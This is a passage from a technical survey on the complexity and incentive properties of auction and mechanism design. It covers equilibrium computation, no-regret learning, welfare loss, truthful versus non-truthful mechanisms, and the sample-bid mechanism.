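Conitzer and Sandholm designed the team example so that the manager's best lie would be hard to find. Sellers don't use first-price auctions for that purpose. These auctions are easy to explain and run, but each bidder has to decide how far below its value to bid. How hard this is depends on what the bidder knows. If it knows how its rivals bid, it only has to find its best reply. If its rivals are also still deciding how to bid, the bidders have to find an equilibrium. A bidder that knows nothing about its rivals but often bids against them can try to learn from experience.

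### Replying to known rivals

In a first-price auction for one item, a bidder can quickly work out its best reply if it knows each rival's strategy and value distribution, and if bids must come from a short list, such as whole dollars. Its expected profit from a bid is its value minus the bid, times the probability of winning. Ties make this probability harder to calculate, because the seller picks at random among the highest bidders, and with 30 rivals there are more than a billion sets of rivals who might tie. In *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2021) avoid listing these sets by adding the rivals one at a time and tracking only how many have matched the bid being considered while the rest have bid less. With 30 rivals, this takes a few hundred small calculations for each possible bid.

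Finding a best response is harder when several auctions run at once. Suppose a firm needs one van, and three dealers each auction a van at the same time under second-price rules. Bidding its full value would be the firm's best strategy in a single second-price auction, but if it does so in all three, it may end up with three vans.

Say there are four equally likely situations. Van A is cheap in situations 1 and 2, van B in 3 and 4, and van C in 1 and 3. In the other situations, the rival bid on each van is more than the van is worth to the firm. If the firm bids moderately on A and B, it gets exactly one cheap van in every situation. If it bids moderately on A and C, it gets two vans in situation 1 and none in situation 4. When each van is cheap equally often, the firm should bid on the smallest set of vans that includes a cheap one in every situation. This is the set cover problem, which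 is NP-complete. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Learning in Auctions*, use it to prove that finding the best reply is NP-hard even for a bidder who wants one item, values all the items equally and has a complete list of the possible rival bids.

Cai and Papadimitriou, in *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity*, study bidders who know only the probabilities of their rivals' values. Suppose there are 30 ordinary items, and the rival for each bids high or low with equal chances. A sensible bidder wins the items with low rival bids, so it could win any of more than a billion combinations. Some of these combinations slightly lower the value of an extra item. Cai and Papadimitriou set the extra item's price so that it is worth buying only if fewer than half of the combinations lower its value. To decide whether to buy it, the bidder has to know whether most of a huge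 number of cases satisfy a formula, which researchers presume to be far harder than an NP-complete problem. Checking whether a given bid is the best reply is just as hard.

### Finding an equilibrium

Formulas such as bidding half one's value exist for auctions in which all bidders' values come from the same distribution and any bid is possible. But real bids come in steps, which generally leaves no formula.

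Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example with three bidders, whose values are uniform between 0 and 1 and who may bid only 0 or 1/2. In equilibrium, each bids 1/2 if its value is above some threshold *t*. A bidder whose value is exactly *t* must do equally well with either bid. If it bids 0, it wins only when both rivals also bid 0, and then only one time in three, so its expected gain is *t*³/3. If it bids 1/2, it wins with probability (1 + *t* + *t*²)/3 and gains *t* − 1/2 when it wins. The expected gains are equal when *t*² + *t* = 1, so *t* is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. This is irrational, so a computer cannot write it exactly as a fraction. Researchers therefore usually look for an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

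An equilibrium always exists in this model, so NP-completeness is a poor measure of how hard it is to find one. Researchers instead use a class of problems called PPAD. Solving a PPAD problem is like looking for a dead end in a building with an enormous number of rooms and one-way doors, where each room has at most one way in and one way out. You start in a room with a way out but no way in. You can never return to a room you have visited, because it would need another way in, and the number of rooms is finite, so you must eventually reach a dead end. But the walk may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a reliable shortcut.

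PPAD is the class of problems that can be turned into a search of this kind. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class can be turned into it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game is PPAD-complete. Most researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no fast algorithm, and finding one would disprove some assumptions that cryptographers rely on.

Whether the first-price auction for one item is hard in this sense depends on what bidders believe. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete if beliefs are subjective, meaning that two bidders may disagree about how a third bidder's value is distributed. Their proof uses many bidders but few possible bids. They also give a fast method for cases where both numbers are fixed.

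Economists usually assume that everyone shares the same beliefs. *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules* (Chen and Peng, 2023) shows that finding an equilibrium can still be PPAD-complete under this assumption, but the proof needs an unusual tie-breaking rule, in which the seller sets each bidder's chance of winning when two or three bidders tie. For the usual rule, which gives tied bidders equal chances, the paper provides an approximation scheme. Its running time grows only as the fourth power of the number of bidders for any fixed accuracy, but may grow very quickly with the accuracy required.

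Two papers from 2026 narrow the gap from opposite sides. *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which bidders' values are correlated, as when an oil field that is valuable to one company is likely to be valuable to others. It shows that finding an equilibrium in which bidders may randomise is PPAD-complete when tied bidders are equally likely to win, even with only three possible bids and a fixed required accuracy.

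By contrast, *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast method for finding an equilibrium when bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution. The method starts by guessing the profit of a bidder with the highest possible value. It then works down from the highest bid, computing the value at which a bidder should switch from each bid to the next. A wrong guess puts the lowest switching point in the wrong place, so the method adjusts the guess and tries again. Ten more digits of accuracy take only a little more time. Any hardness for independent values must therefore come from differences between bidders, and Chen and colleagues describe the case of independent values with differing bidders as wide open.

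### Equilibria with several items

Separate auctions for several items are harder. Cai and Papadimitriou prove that finding a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of simultaneous second-price auctions is at least as hard as their counting problem, and that even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard to find. In their proofs, all but one of the bidders value each bundle at the sum of its items' values, so bidding honestly is a dominant strategy for them. The difficulty comes from the remaining bidder, whose preferences are slightly more complicated.

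Finding an equilibrium can be easy if the bidders' values are known. Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg (2014), in *On the Complexity of Computing an Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions*, start from any allocation and let bidders steal items from each other. Suppose Ann values item A at 10, item B at 8 and the pair at 12, while Ben values them at 6, 7 and 9. Ann starts with both items and bids 10 on A and 2 on B, because B adds only 2 to her value once she has A. B is worth 7 to Ben, so he steals it with a bid of 7. Getting B back would add only 2 to Ann's value, and taking A would add only 2 to Ben's, so neither wants to steal again. This is an equilibrium, and the total value has risen from 12 to 17.

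Every steal raises welfare, so the final equilibrium is at least as good as the starting allocation. The number of steals stays manageable if there are few bidders and each item adds less value the more a bidder has, or if each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of its item values, capped at a budget. If we assume only that two bundles are never worth more together than apart, finding an equilibrium can take exponential communication, even when everyone knows that one exists. The procedure also has to ask about everyone's values, so the positive result doesn't show that bidders who know only their own values will find the equilibrium by themselves.

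### What the centre inherits

To apply the revelation principle, the centre has to compute the equilibrium that the agents would otherwise have to find. If finding a first-price auction's equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so is computing what the centre needs to run the auction's truthful version. When beliefs are subjective, the centre also needs to know what each bidder believes about every other bidder. *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2021) contrasts this with the long-standing principle in computer systems design of doing the computing where the data is.

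If neither the bidders nor the centre can find the equilibrium, the original auction won't produce its equilibrium outcome, so there is no outcome to copy. A centre that only wants to give one item to the highest-value bidder can hold a second-price auction, which needs no equilibrium computation. The hardness results are a problem for designers who want what a particular non-truthful mechanism achieves in equilibrium.

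Playing well can be hard even when each auction is truthful on its own. Online advertisers often enter thousands of second-price auctions with a fixed budget, and those who bid honestly in all of them may run out of money early. They can instead pace their bids, scaling them all down by a common factor. The best factor for each advertiser depends on the factors the others choose. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) cites a proof by Xi Chen, Christian Kroer and Rachitesh Kumar that finding even one pacing equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

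A designer can also choose a non-truthful mechanism with an easy equilibrium. When all bidders draw their values from the same distribution, the first-price auction has only one equilibrium, and the bidder with the highest value wins. Hartline and Taggart (2018), in *Non-revelation Mechanism Design*, extend this to markets that run many times with different kinds of bidders. Suppose florists and airlines compete for advertising space. The mechanism ranks a florist's bid against other florists' bids from other rounds and treats her value as the average value of florists with that rank. She competes only with other florists, so she faces an auction in which all bidders draw their values from the same distribution. Winners still pay their bids. With *n* kinds of bidder and *T* rounds, the share of welfare lost is at most proportional to the cube root of *n*/*T*, so a thousand times as many rounds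 reduce the bound to a tenth.

### Learning from repeated auctions

A bidder's regret is the average profit it would have made with the best single bid in hindsight, minus the average profit it actually made. A no-regret method makes this regret shrink towards zero over many rounds, whatever the rivals do. For a single item, such methods are simple. Multiplicative weights, for example, gives each possible bid a weight, raises the weights of bids that would have done well in the last round, and picks the next bid at random in proportion to the weights.

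With 20 simultaneous auctions and ten possible bids in each, a bidder has 10^20 combinations of bids to choose from. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis prove that no fast method achieves low regret for bidders in simultaneous second-price auctions, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems quickly. This holds even for a bidder who wants only one item.

The proof shows that we could use a fast no-regret learner, if one existed, to solve the van problem. We could draw situations at random from the firm's list, let the learner bid for many rounds, and compute its average profit. This would be at least about as high as the profit from the best fixed bids. It couldn't be much higher, because past situations don't help to predict the next one. We could therefore use the average to estimate how much the firm can make, which is NP-hard to work out.

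Daskalakis and Syrgkanis propose a weaker standard called no-envy learning, which compares a bidder's profit with what the bidder would have made by buying the best fixed bundle in every round at its average price. For the firm, this means doing at least as well as it would by always buying van B, whatever the price. The firm would do better by bidding on both A and B to get whichever is cheap, but a no-envy learner doesn't have to find that plan.

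They give a fast no-envy method for a broad class of preferences, including those of any bidder who values each extra item less the more items it already has. The method assumes that the bidder can quickly work out which bundle it would buy at given prices. If every bidder uses it, average welfare approaches at least half of the best possible. They also cite a result by Mark Braverman and others on a large class of auctions in which no-regret learning is fast. In these auctions, the share of the best possible welfare that can be guaranteed falls as the number of items grows, roughly in proportion to one divided by the logarithm of that number.

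These hardness results are about the worst case. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, a 2023 paper on learning algorithms that play against each other, treats the complexity of equilibria as a separate question from whether such algorithms settle near an equilibrium.

### How much welfare is lost

If bidders' values come from different distributions, a first-price auction can sell the item to someone other than the bidder who values it most, even in equilibrium, because a bidder who expects weak competition bids further below its value. The equilibrium is usually difficult to compute, but a method called a smoothness argument can bound the welfare loss without computing the equilibrium.

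Let *v* be a bidder's value and *p* the winning bid in equilibrium. Suppose the bidder bids *v*/2 instead of following its strategy. If every rival bids less, it wins and makes *v*/2. Otherwise *p* is at least *v*/2. In both cases its profit is at least *v*/2 − *p* and never negative. Its equilibrium strategy must do at least as well on average. We use the first bound for the bidder with the highest value and zero for everyone else, so the bidders' total profit plus the price is on average at least half the highest value. Welfare is total profit plus the price, so average welfare is at least half of the best possible.

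A better alternative bid gives a better guarantee. Suppose the bidder picks a bid *b* at random between 0 and (1 − 1/*e*)*v*, with density 1/(*v* − *b*). Winning with a bid of *b* earns *v* − *b*, which cancels the density, so the expected profit is at least (1 − 1/*e*)*v* − *p*. The same steps show that welfare is at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible, so the price of anarchy is at most *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58. Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos proved this bound in 2013. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) points out that the argument relies only on each player's best response to the others.

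Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient*, showed that welfare in the worst equilibrium of a first-price auction is exactly 1 − 1/*e*², or about 86.5 per cent, of the best possible, so the price of anarchy is about 1.16.

The 63 per cent guarantee also covers bidders who haven't reached an equilibrium, as long as they have no regret. The argument requires only that each bidder does as well on average as it would with the random bid. If bidders fall short of this, the guaranteed welfare drops by their total shortfall. A bidder who always bids its full value makes no profit and may fall far short, though if everybody did this, the item would go to the bidder who values it most. Jin and Lu's exact figure applies only to equilibria. *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022) adds that some first-price auctions have no equilibrium, and that the figure implies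 nothing about their efficiency.

In *Simultaneous Auctions without Complements are (almost) Efficient*, Feldman, Fu and colleagues prove that if two bundles are never worth more together than apart, any Bayes-Nash equilibrium of simultaneous first-price auctions achieves at least half of the best possible welfare. For simultaneous second-price auctions, the guarantee is a quarter.

No such guarantee holds for bidders who need whole bundles and pay what they bid. Suppose an airport sells ten slots. Two large airlines each want all ten and value the full set at 10. Ten small airlines each want a different slot and value it at 9. If both large airlines bid 10 and the small ones bid nothing, no small airline can win by itself, because it would have to bid more than 10 for a slot worth 9. This is an equilibrium with a total value of 10, although giving the slots to the small airlines would produce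 90. Hartline and Taggart note that in such auctions the best welfare can exceed the equilibrium welfare by a factor as large as the number of items.

### Software that bids for its user

Many advertisers now tell a program what a click is worth to them, and the program bids for them in a long series of auctions. This resembles the construction in the proof of the revelation principle, so one might expect advertisers to do best by telling their program the truth.

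Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, show that this can fail in second-price auctions, where honesty is a dominant strategy for people who bid for themselves. They study two users with fixed values whose programs use multiplicative weights. When the values are 1 and 0.5, the higher-value user's program learns to bid above 0.5 and always wins. The other program then earns nothing from any bid up to 0.5, so its learning doesn't favor 0.5 over 0.1. Its bids stay spread out below 0.5, so the winner pays only about 0.27 on average.

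Suppose the first user's value is really 0.4. If she tells her program the truth, it always loses. If she tells it her value is 1, it always wins at an average price of 0.27, so she makes about 0.13 per auction and the item goes to the user who values it less. The programs have no regret, but they don't learn the dominant strategy. Earlier work found that they do learn it if they all begin with a long enough period of random bidding.

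The proof of the revelation principle doesn't apply when agents use learning programs to play for them, because the proof holds the other agents' play fixed, whereas an agent who lies to its own program also changes what the rival programs learn to do.

Kolumbus and Nisan find the opposite in first-price auctions when two users' programs rarely repeat bids that have done badly and their bidding eventually settles down. The user with the higher value then wins almost every time, at a price close to the other's value. The users are effectively in a second-price auction, so any gain from lying to their programs vanishes over time.

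This result doesn't cover every no-regret program. Suppose both users have a value of 1, and their programs always bid the same amount, choosing 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 equally often. Each user makes about 0.271 per auction on average. No fixed bid would earn more than about 0.27, so neither program has any regret, yet the seller receives less than half of what honest second-price bidding would bring. With two advertising slots in a first-price format, users can also gain by misreporting. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, one user exaggerates its value as much as possible and the other understates its value somewhat. The auctioneer then gets 11 per cent of the total welfare, compared with 31 per cent when both are honest.

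The problem also arises outside auctions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose programs decide how much to produce. Each unit costs 1/2 to make, and the market price is 1 minus total output. If both firms report their true costs, each produces 1/6 and earns a profit of 1/36. One firm can raise its profit to 1/32 by reporting a cost of 3/8, because its program then produces more and the rival's program responds by producing less. When both firms misreport as well as they can, each reports 2/5, produces 1/5 and earns only 1/50, while buyers gain from the lower price. The paper also proves that even a player with a dominant strategy may gain by misreporting, if it would do better by committing to another strategy and letting the other player respond.

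Later papers give the programs or the seller more options. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), programs can pay each other during a series of second-price auctions. The user with the highest value can set up small payments that lead the other programs to bid zero, and the seller may then receive nothing.

Advertisers often give their bidding programs a budget and a target cost for each sale instead of a value. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) describes an earlier test of whether an auction rewards honest reports. The test requires every equilibrium after an honest report to be at least as good for the advertiser as every equilibrium after a false one, and both first-price and second-price auctions fail it. The paper proposes a weaker test, which requires only that an advertiser never strictly prefer a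 false report.

Sellers can exploit learning programs too. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) studies an auctioneer who can change the auction format from round to round while the bidders use no-regret methods. It looks for learning methods that limit the auctioneer's total revenue for any distribution of the bidders' values.

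## What does a designer lose by insisting on truthful mechanisms?

A truthful mechanism spares the agents the work of finding a good strategy, but a designer who accepts only truthful mechanisms may get less welfare or revenue. This can happen because a good outcome is easy to compute if the agents are assumed to be honest but hard to compute if the mechanism must also make honesty their best strategy. It can also happen because the agents know how types are distributed and the designer doesn't.

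### Two bidders

With two bidders, selling all the items as one lot is truthful and guarantees half of the best possible welfare. VCG guarantees all of it but may need exponential communication. Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020), in *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*, study what is possible between these two extremes when bidders have several uses for what they win.

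Suppose a bidder could use four plots of land as a farm, where the plots would be worth 3, 3, 1 and 0, or as a campsite, where they would be worth 0, 1, 2 and 4. A bundle is worth its total in the better use, so the first two plots are worth 6 (as a farm), the last two are worth 6 (as a campsite), and all four are worth 7. Researchers call a valuation XOS if each bundle's value is its highest total across several such lists of item values. The class includes every valuation in which an extra item adds less value the more items the bidder already has.

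If two XOS bidders are honest, a known protocol with polynomial communication guarantees 3/4 of the best possible welfare. Roughly, the centre divides each item into shares, as if it were divisible, and each bidder then claims the whole item with probability equal to their share. In the worst case each bidder has half of every item, so with probability 1/4 nobody claims a given item. With *n* bidders the guarantee is 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, which is about 70 per cent for three bidders and falls towards 63 per cent as *n* grows.

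Assadi and colleagues prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee more than 3/4 − 1/240, or about 74.6 per cent. That is less than half a percentage point below 3/4, but nobody had previously proved any such gap between truthful mechanisms and honest protocols.

### How the proof works

In a truthful mechanism, Alice's type fixes a menu for Bob, a list of prices for the bundles he can get, and Bob receives the bundle that gives him the most profit. In a second-price auction of a painting, for example, Bob can buy the painting at the price Alice bid, or get nothing and pay nothing. Dobzinski proved in 2016 that the menus in a truthful mechanism with little communication must have short descriptions. For two XOS bidders, he showed that any such mechanism can be turned into a simultaneous protocol with the same guarantee, in which each bidder sends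 one short message without hearing from the other. Assadi and colleagues therefore only had to show that simultaneous protocols can't do better than 74.6 per cent, even if the bidders are honest.

They build on an earlier construction, in which each bidder has exponentially many lists. Each list gives half of the *m* items value 1 and the rest value 0. Alice's lists are random but biased towards a certain set of items, and Bob's are biased towards a set that overlaps with hers. An ordinary list of Alice's therefore shares many items with an ordinary list of Bob's, and together they cover only about 20/27 of the items. But Alice may also have one special list, and Bob another that covers exactly the other half of the items, in which case the best welfare is *m*.

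Alice can't recognise her special list until she knows which items Bob's lists lean towards. In two rounds, the bidders could tell each other which items their lists lean towards and then look for the special lists, but in one round Alice would have to describe all her lists.

This isn't yet enough, because the centre can do well without knowing whether the special lists exist. It can give Alice the items on one of her ordinary lists and Bob the rest. If Bob has a special list, he still gets at least *m*/4 from it, so the total is at least 3/4 of the maximum. Assadi and colleagues therefore put two of these structures on the same items and hide the special lists in one of them, chosen at random. They correlate the structures so that any allocation above the bound would reveal which one contains the special lists, and the centre can't learn this from short simultaneous messages.

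To rule out a guarantee of 179/240 + *ε*, the theorem's proof assumes more than 10^10/*ε*² items. Ruling out 3/4 means setting *ε* to 1/240, which requires more than 576 trillion items. The theorem also covers randomised mechanisms that reach the guarantee slightly more than half the time, but not those that reach it only on average.

The theorem compares truthful mechanisms with a protocol whose bidders are assumed to be honest, not with a non-truthful mechanism in equilibrium. "Truthful" here means that following the prescribed behaviour is an ex post equilibrium, whatever that behaviour is. The bound therefore also applies to a mechanism in which bidders shade their bids, if the shading is an ex post equilibrium. A non-truthful mechanism can beat the bound only under a weaker solution concept, such as Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

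### More bidders

The result doesn't show a gap for three XOS bidders, because with three, even honest protocols guarantee only about 70 per cent. Ron, Thomas and colleagues found the first gap for more than two bidders in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024). Their bidders are either single-minded, wanting one particular bundle, or subadditive, meaning that two bundles are never worth more together than apart. With three such bidders, honest protocols can guarantee half the best possible welfare, but deterministic truthful mechanisms with polynomial communication can't guarantee more than (√3 − 1)/2, or about 36.6 per cent.

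The number comes from a pricing problem. Suppose two subadditive bidders could get a total value of 100 from the items, and the centre quotes the single-minded bidder a price of *p* for her bundle.

- If her value is just above *p*, she buys the bundle, and the remaining items may be worthless to the others. Welfare is then about *p*, although 100 was possible.
- If her value is just below *p*, she doesn't buy, and the others might have been able to get 100 without her bundle. The best possible welfare is then about 100 + *p*, but the centre can't count on finding more than 50 for two subadditive bidders without exponential communication.

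A price of 50 guarantees only a third in the second case, and a price of 20 guarantees only a fifth in the first. The best price is 36.6, which guarantees 36.6 per cent in both. The full proof has to show that the centre can't tell the two cases apart with polynomial communication.

The gap persists for slightly larger groups, as long as the number of bidders grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, show that it disappears beyond that rate. When there are many bidders of both kinds, even protocols with honest bidders can't guarantee more than about a third, so a limit of 36.6 per cent on truthful mechanisms is no longer evidence that truthfulness lowers the guarantee.

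The proven gaps are much smaller than the gaps between the best known methods. For XOS bidders, honest protocols guarantee at least 63 per cent however many items there are, while the share guaranteed by the best known deterministic truthful mechanism falls in proportion to √(log *m*/*m*). Nobody knows whether a better one exists. Qiu proves limits for deterministic mechanisms with dominant strategies in which bidders can neither lose money nor be paid. If preferences are arbitrary, the best such mechanism with polynomial communication guarantees a share proportional to log *m*/*m*, compared with 1/√*m* for honest protocols. For XOS bidders, the share guaranteed by these mechanisms must fall at least as fast as the fifth root of log *m*/*m*.

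Randomisation removes most of this loss. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) gives a randomised mechanism for XOS bidders that guarantees a share of the optimal welfare proportional to 1/log log *m*, and honesty is a dominant strategy whatever random choices the mechanism makes. For a million items, log log *m* is about 2.6, though the guarantee also includes an unspecified constant.

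### If the centre knows how types are distributed

These limits concern the worst case. A centre that knows the distribution of types can aim for high average welfare instead, and simple truthful mechanisms then do well.

Suppose buyers with independent values arrive one at a time, and a seller offers them one painting at a fixed price, chosen so that it sells with probability one half. Each buyer does best by buying whenever their value is above the price. The seller's expected income is half the price. Each buyer finds the painting still available with probability at least one half, so the buyers' total expected profit is at least half of the expected amount by which the highest value exceeds the price. Income and profit together are therefore at least half of the expected highest value.

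Rubinstein and Singla extend this idea to many items and XOS buyers, with prices at which each item sells about half of the time. Their mechanism gets arbitrarily close to half of the best average welfare, and the number of samples it needs from the distribution to set the prices grows only like log log *m*. Truthfulness isn't what limits the guarantee to half, because even with one item and honest buyers, nobody can guarantee more if buyers come in a fixed order and the seller has to decide about each before seeing the next.

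### Replacing a report with a random one

Hartline and Lucier (2009), in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, go further and turn any algorithm into a Bayes-Nash truthful mechanism with almost the same average welfare. Each agent's type is a single number, its value for being chosen. For example, the agents might be airlines that each want one publicly known bundle of slots, and the algorithm chooses which airlines get their bundles.

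Such an algorithm can be made truthful with suitable payments if and only if an agent's chance of being chosen never falls as its reported value rises. Shortcuts often break this rule. Suppose an agent's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the algorithm chooses it with these probabilities, averaged over the other agents' values:

| Agent's value | Chance under the algorithm | Chance after resampling |
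|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| From 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Above 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

An agent with a value of 0.9 would like to claim 0.5. In Hartline and Lucier's remedy, the centre discards any report above 1/3, draws a new value at random from the part of the distribution above 1/3, and gives that to the algorithm. Every agent who reports a value above 1/3 then has the same chance, the average of 0.8 and 0.5, so the chance no longer falls as the value rises.

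Redrawing doesn't change the other agents' chances, because the redrawn value has exactly the same distribution as the original. If the centre had instead replaced every report above 1/3 with a fixed number, such as 0.5, that number would have appeared too often in the algorithm's input, and the other agents' chances would have changed. Because redrawing avoids this, the centre can repair each agent's curve separately.

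Welfare can't fall, because averaging moves some of the chance of being chosen from lower values to higher ones. In the example, the agent's average contribution to welfare rises from 0.283 to 0.30. The interval must be chosen carefully. If agents with values below 1/3 had a chance of 0.7, the average of 0.65 would still be lower than 0.7, so the interval would have to extend down to 0.

The chances determine the payments. An agent with a value below 1/3 pays nothing, and an agent with a higher value pays 0.15 on average. Reporting a value above 1/3 instead of below it raises an agent's chance by 0.45 and its average payment by 0.15. That is worthwhile exactly when the agent's value is above 1/3, so agents do best by reporting truthfully.

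The centre may not know the curve, but can estimate it by running the algorithm many times on random types. Small errors in the estimate could still leave agents a slight reason to lie, so the centre mixes the repaired algorithm with a rule under which an agent's chance of winning clearly rises with its value. This makes honesty exactly optimal on average. The total welfare loss can be made as small as one likes, and the running time grows polynomially with the number of agents and the required accuracy.

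### Types that are not single numbers

If a type is a list of values for bundles, types have no natural order and there are no intervals to average over. Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian (2015), in *Bayesian incentive compatibility via matchings*, solve this by making each agent compete with imaginary copies of itself. Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues (2017), in *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, describe the procedure:

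1. The centre draws several random types from the agent's distribution and adds the agent's reported type. These are the replicas.
2. It draws an equal number of random types as surrogates.
3. It works out how much each replica would value the outcome that the algorithm produces, on average, when the agent reports each surrogate.
4. It pairs replicas with surrogates so that the total value is as large as possible.
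5. It gives the algorithm the surrogate paired with the agent's own report.

Suppose an agent reports type A, the other replica has type B, and the two surrogates have types A and B. Reporting A leads to an outcome worth 3 to type A and 4 to type B, while reporting B leads to one worth 5 to either. Pairing each replica with the surrogate of its own type gives a total value of 3 + 5 = 8, and swapping them gives 5 + 4 = 9. The centre therefore submits B to the algorithm on the agent's behalf. It charges the agent the VCG payment of 1, because the other replica gets 4 instead of 5. The agent is left with 4, compared with 3 without the procedure.

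An agent does best by reporting truthfully because this is a VCG mechanism with the surrogates as the items for sale. The other agents again see no difference, because every surrogate gets a partner and the real agent is equally likely to be any of the replicas. With many replicas and surrogates, most replicas can be matched to a similar surrogate, so little welfare is lost.

In step 3 the centre can only estimate the averages, which leaves small incentives to lie. *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments* (Bei and Huang, 2010), which independently gives a similar reduction, also achieves only approximate honesty. Dughmi and colleagues remove the error by choosing surrogates at random with the right probabilities, which they can do without knowing the averages. Suppose two surrogates have unknown average values of 0.2 and 0.6. The centre picks one at random, runs the algorithm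 once, and accepts the surrogate with a probability equal to the value of the result. If it doesn't accept, it starts again, so it ends up with the second surrogate exactly three times as often as the first. Their method uses a more elaborate version that favours good surrogates more strongly. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (2019) adapts the matching to revenue.

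### Where the reductions stop working

In *On the Impossibility of Black-Box Transformations in Mechanism Design* (2011), Shuchi Chawla, Nicole Immorlica and Brendan Lucier study methods that can run an algorithm but know nothing else about the problem it solves. They show that no such method can both make honesty a dominant strategy and preserve the algorithm's worst-case guarantee, even approximately. Resampling doesn't preserve the guarantee either. It may turn a report of 0.9 into 0.4 when the other agents' values make this a serious mistake, and the compensating gains come in other cases.

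Chawla and colleagues also prove that no such method works for minimising the time at which the last of several machines finishes its jobs, even if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average. Unlike this finishing time, welfare is a sum, so the centre can repair one agent's contribution without harming the others'.

The running time of the matching method depends on the number of possible types. If a buyer has a high or a low value for each of 40 goods, there are about a trillion types, although 40 bits describe any one of them. *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos, 2019) proves that this dependence is unavoidable. It considers one buyer whose values for *n* goods are independent and add up, and a seller who doesn't know which combinations of goods are feasible. For some algorithms, any fast reduction loses a factor of average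 welfare that grows like the fourth root of *n*. The paper's example is a cloud company that rents out virtual machines, where the people who set prices don't know how the engineers' algorithm fits a customer's order onto the hardware.

The reductions also need payments, so they don't apply to the team example, where the centre can't use money.

### When only the agents know the distribution

Hartline and Lucier point out that the revelation principle still holds when computation must be fast, because if the agents can compute their equilibrium strategies in polynomial time, so can the centre. But, as with the first-price auction, a centre that doesn't know the distribution of types can't work out these strategies.

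In 2018, Yiding Feng and Jason Hartline proposed a measure of what the designer then loses, called the revelation gap. It applies when a single mechanism has to serve a whole class of distributions. For each distribution, one can divide what the best mechanism designed for it would achieve by what the single mechanism achieves. The largest of these ratios is the mechanism's guarantee, and a smaller guarantee is better. The revelation gap is the best guarantee of any truthful mechanism divided by the best guarantee of any mechanism. If it is 1, the designer loses nothing by insisting on truthfulness.

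Feng and Hartline found a gap above 1 for welfare in a setting where an all-pay auction, in which bidders pay their bids whether they win or lose, is optimal for every distribution. The auction's rules don't depend on the distribution, but the bidders take it into account when they bid.

### The sample-bid mechanism

Feng and colleagues found a revenue gap between truthful and non-truthful mechanisms in a market with one seller, one item and one buyer. The seller doesn't know the distribution of the buyer's value but has one sample from it, such as the amount an earlier customer would have paid. The buyer knows her value and the distribution, but not the sample.

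If the mechanism has to be truthful, the seller can use the sample only to set a price. Feng and colleagues assume that truthful mechanisms are scale-invariant, meaning that switching from dollars to cents multiplies every price by 100, so the price is a multiple of the sample, possibly a random multiple. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, a seller who knew this would charge 1/2 and earn 1/4 on average. If the seller has only the sample, the best multiple for this distribution is 3/4, which earns 3/16 on average.

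In the sample-bid mechanism, the buyer bids *b* and gets the item if *b* is higher than the sample *s*. Whether she wins or loses, she pays *α* times the smaller of *b* and *s*, where the seller fixes *α* in advance.

Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1 and *α* is 1. As a buyer with value *v* raises her bid *b*, her expected winnings rise at a rate of *v*. Her expected payment rises at a rate of 1 − *b*, because a higher bid costs more only if the sample is above it. This second rate falls as she bids more, so once an increase is worthwhile, all further increases are too, and she should bid either 0 or 1. If she bids 1, she always wins and pays the sample, which is 1/2 on average. She therefore bids 1 only when her value is above 1/2, and the seller earns 1/4, as much as if the seller had known the distribution.

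The mechanism works because the buyer, who knows the distribution, responds to the average sample, even though the seller sees only one. The buyer in effect faces a fixed price of *α* times the average value, which the seller doesn't know. The same reasoning applies to any distribution with a monotone hazard rate, such as a uniform, normal or exponential distribution. Under these distributions, as the price rises, the proportion of remaining buyers who drop out at each further small increase never falls.

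A value of 1 for *α* would be a bad choice if buyers' values were all similar. If values are uniform between 99 and 101, the effective price is 100, and half of the buyers refuse. With *α* at 0.9, the effective price is 90, and everybody buys. For a suitable *α*, Feng and colleagues prove these guarantees:

| Class of distributions | Sample-bid mechanism | Best possible for scale-invariant truthful mechanisms |
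|---|---|---|
| Monotone hazard rate | 1.296 or better | between 1.543 and 1.575 |
| Regular | 1.835 or better | between 1.957 and 1.996 |

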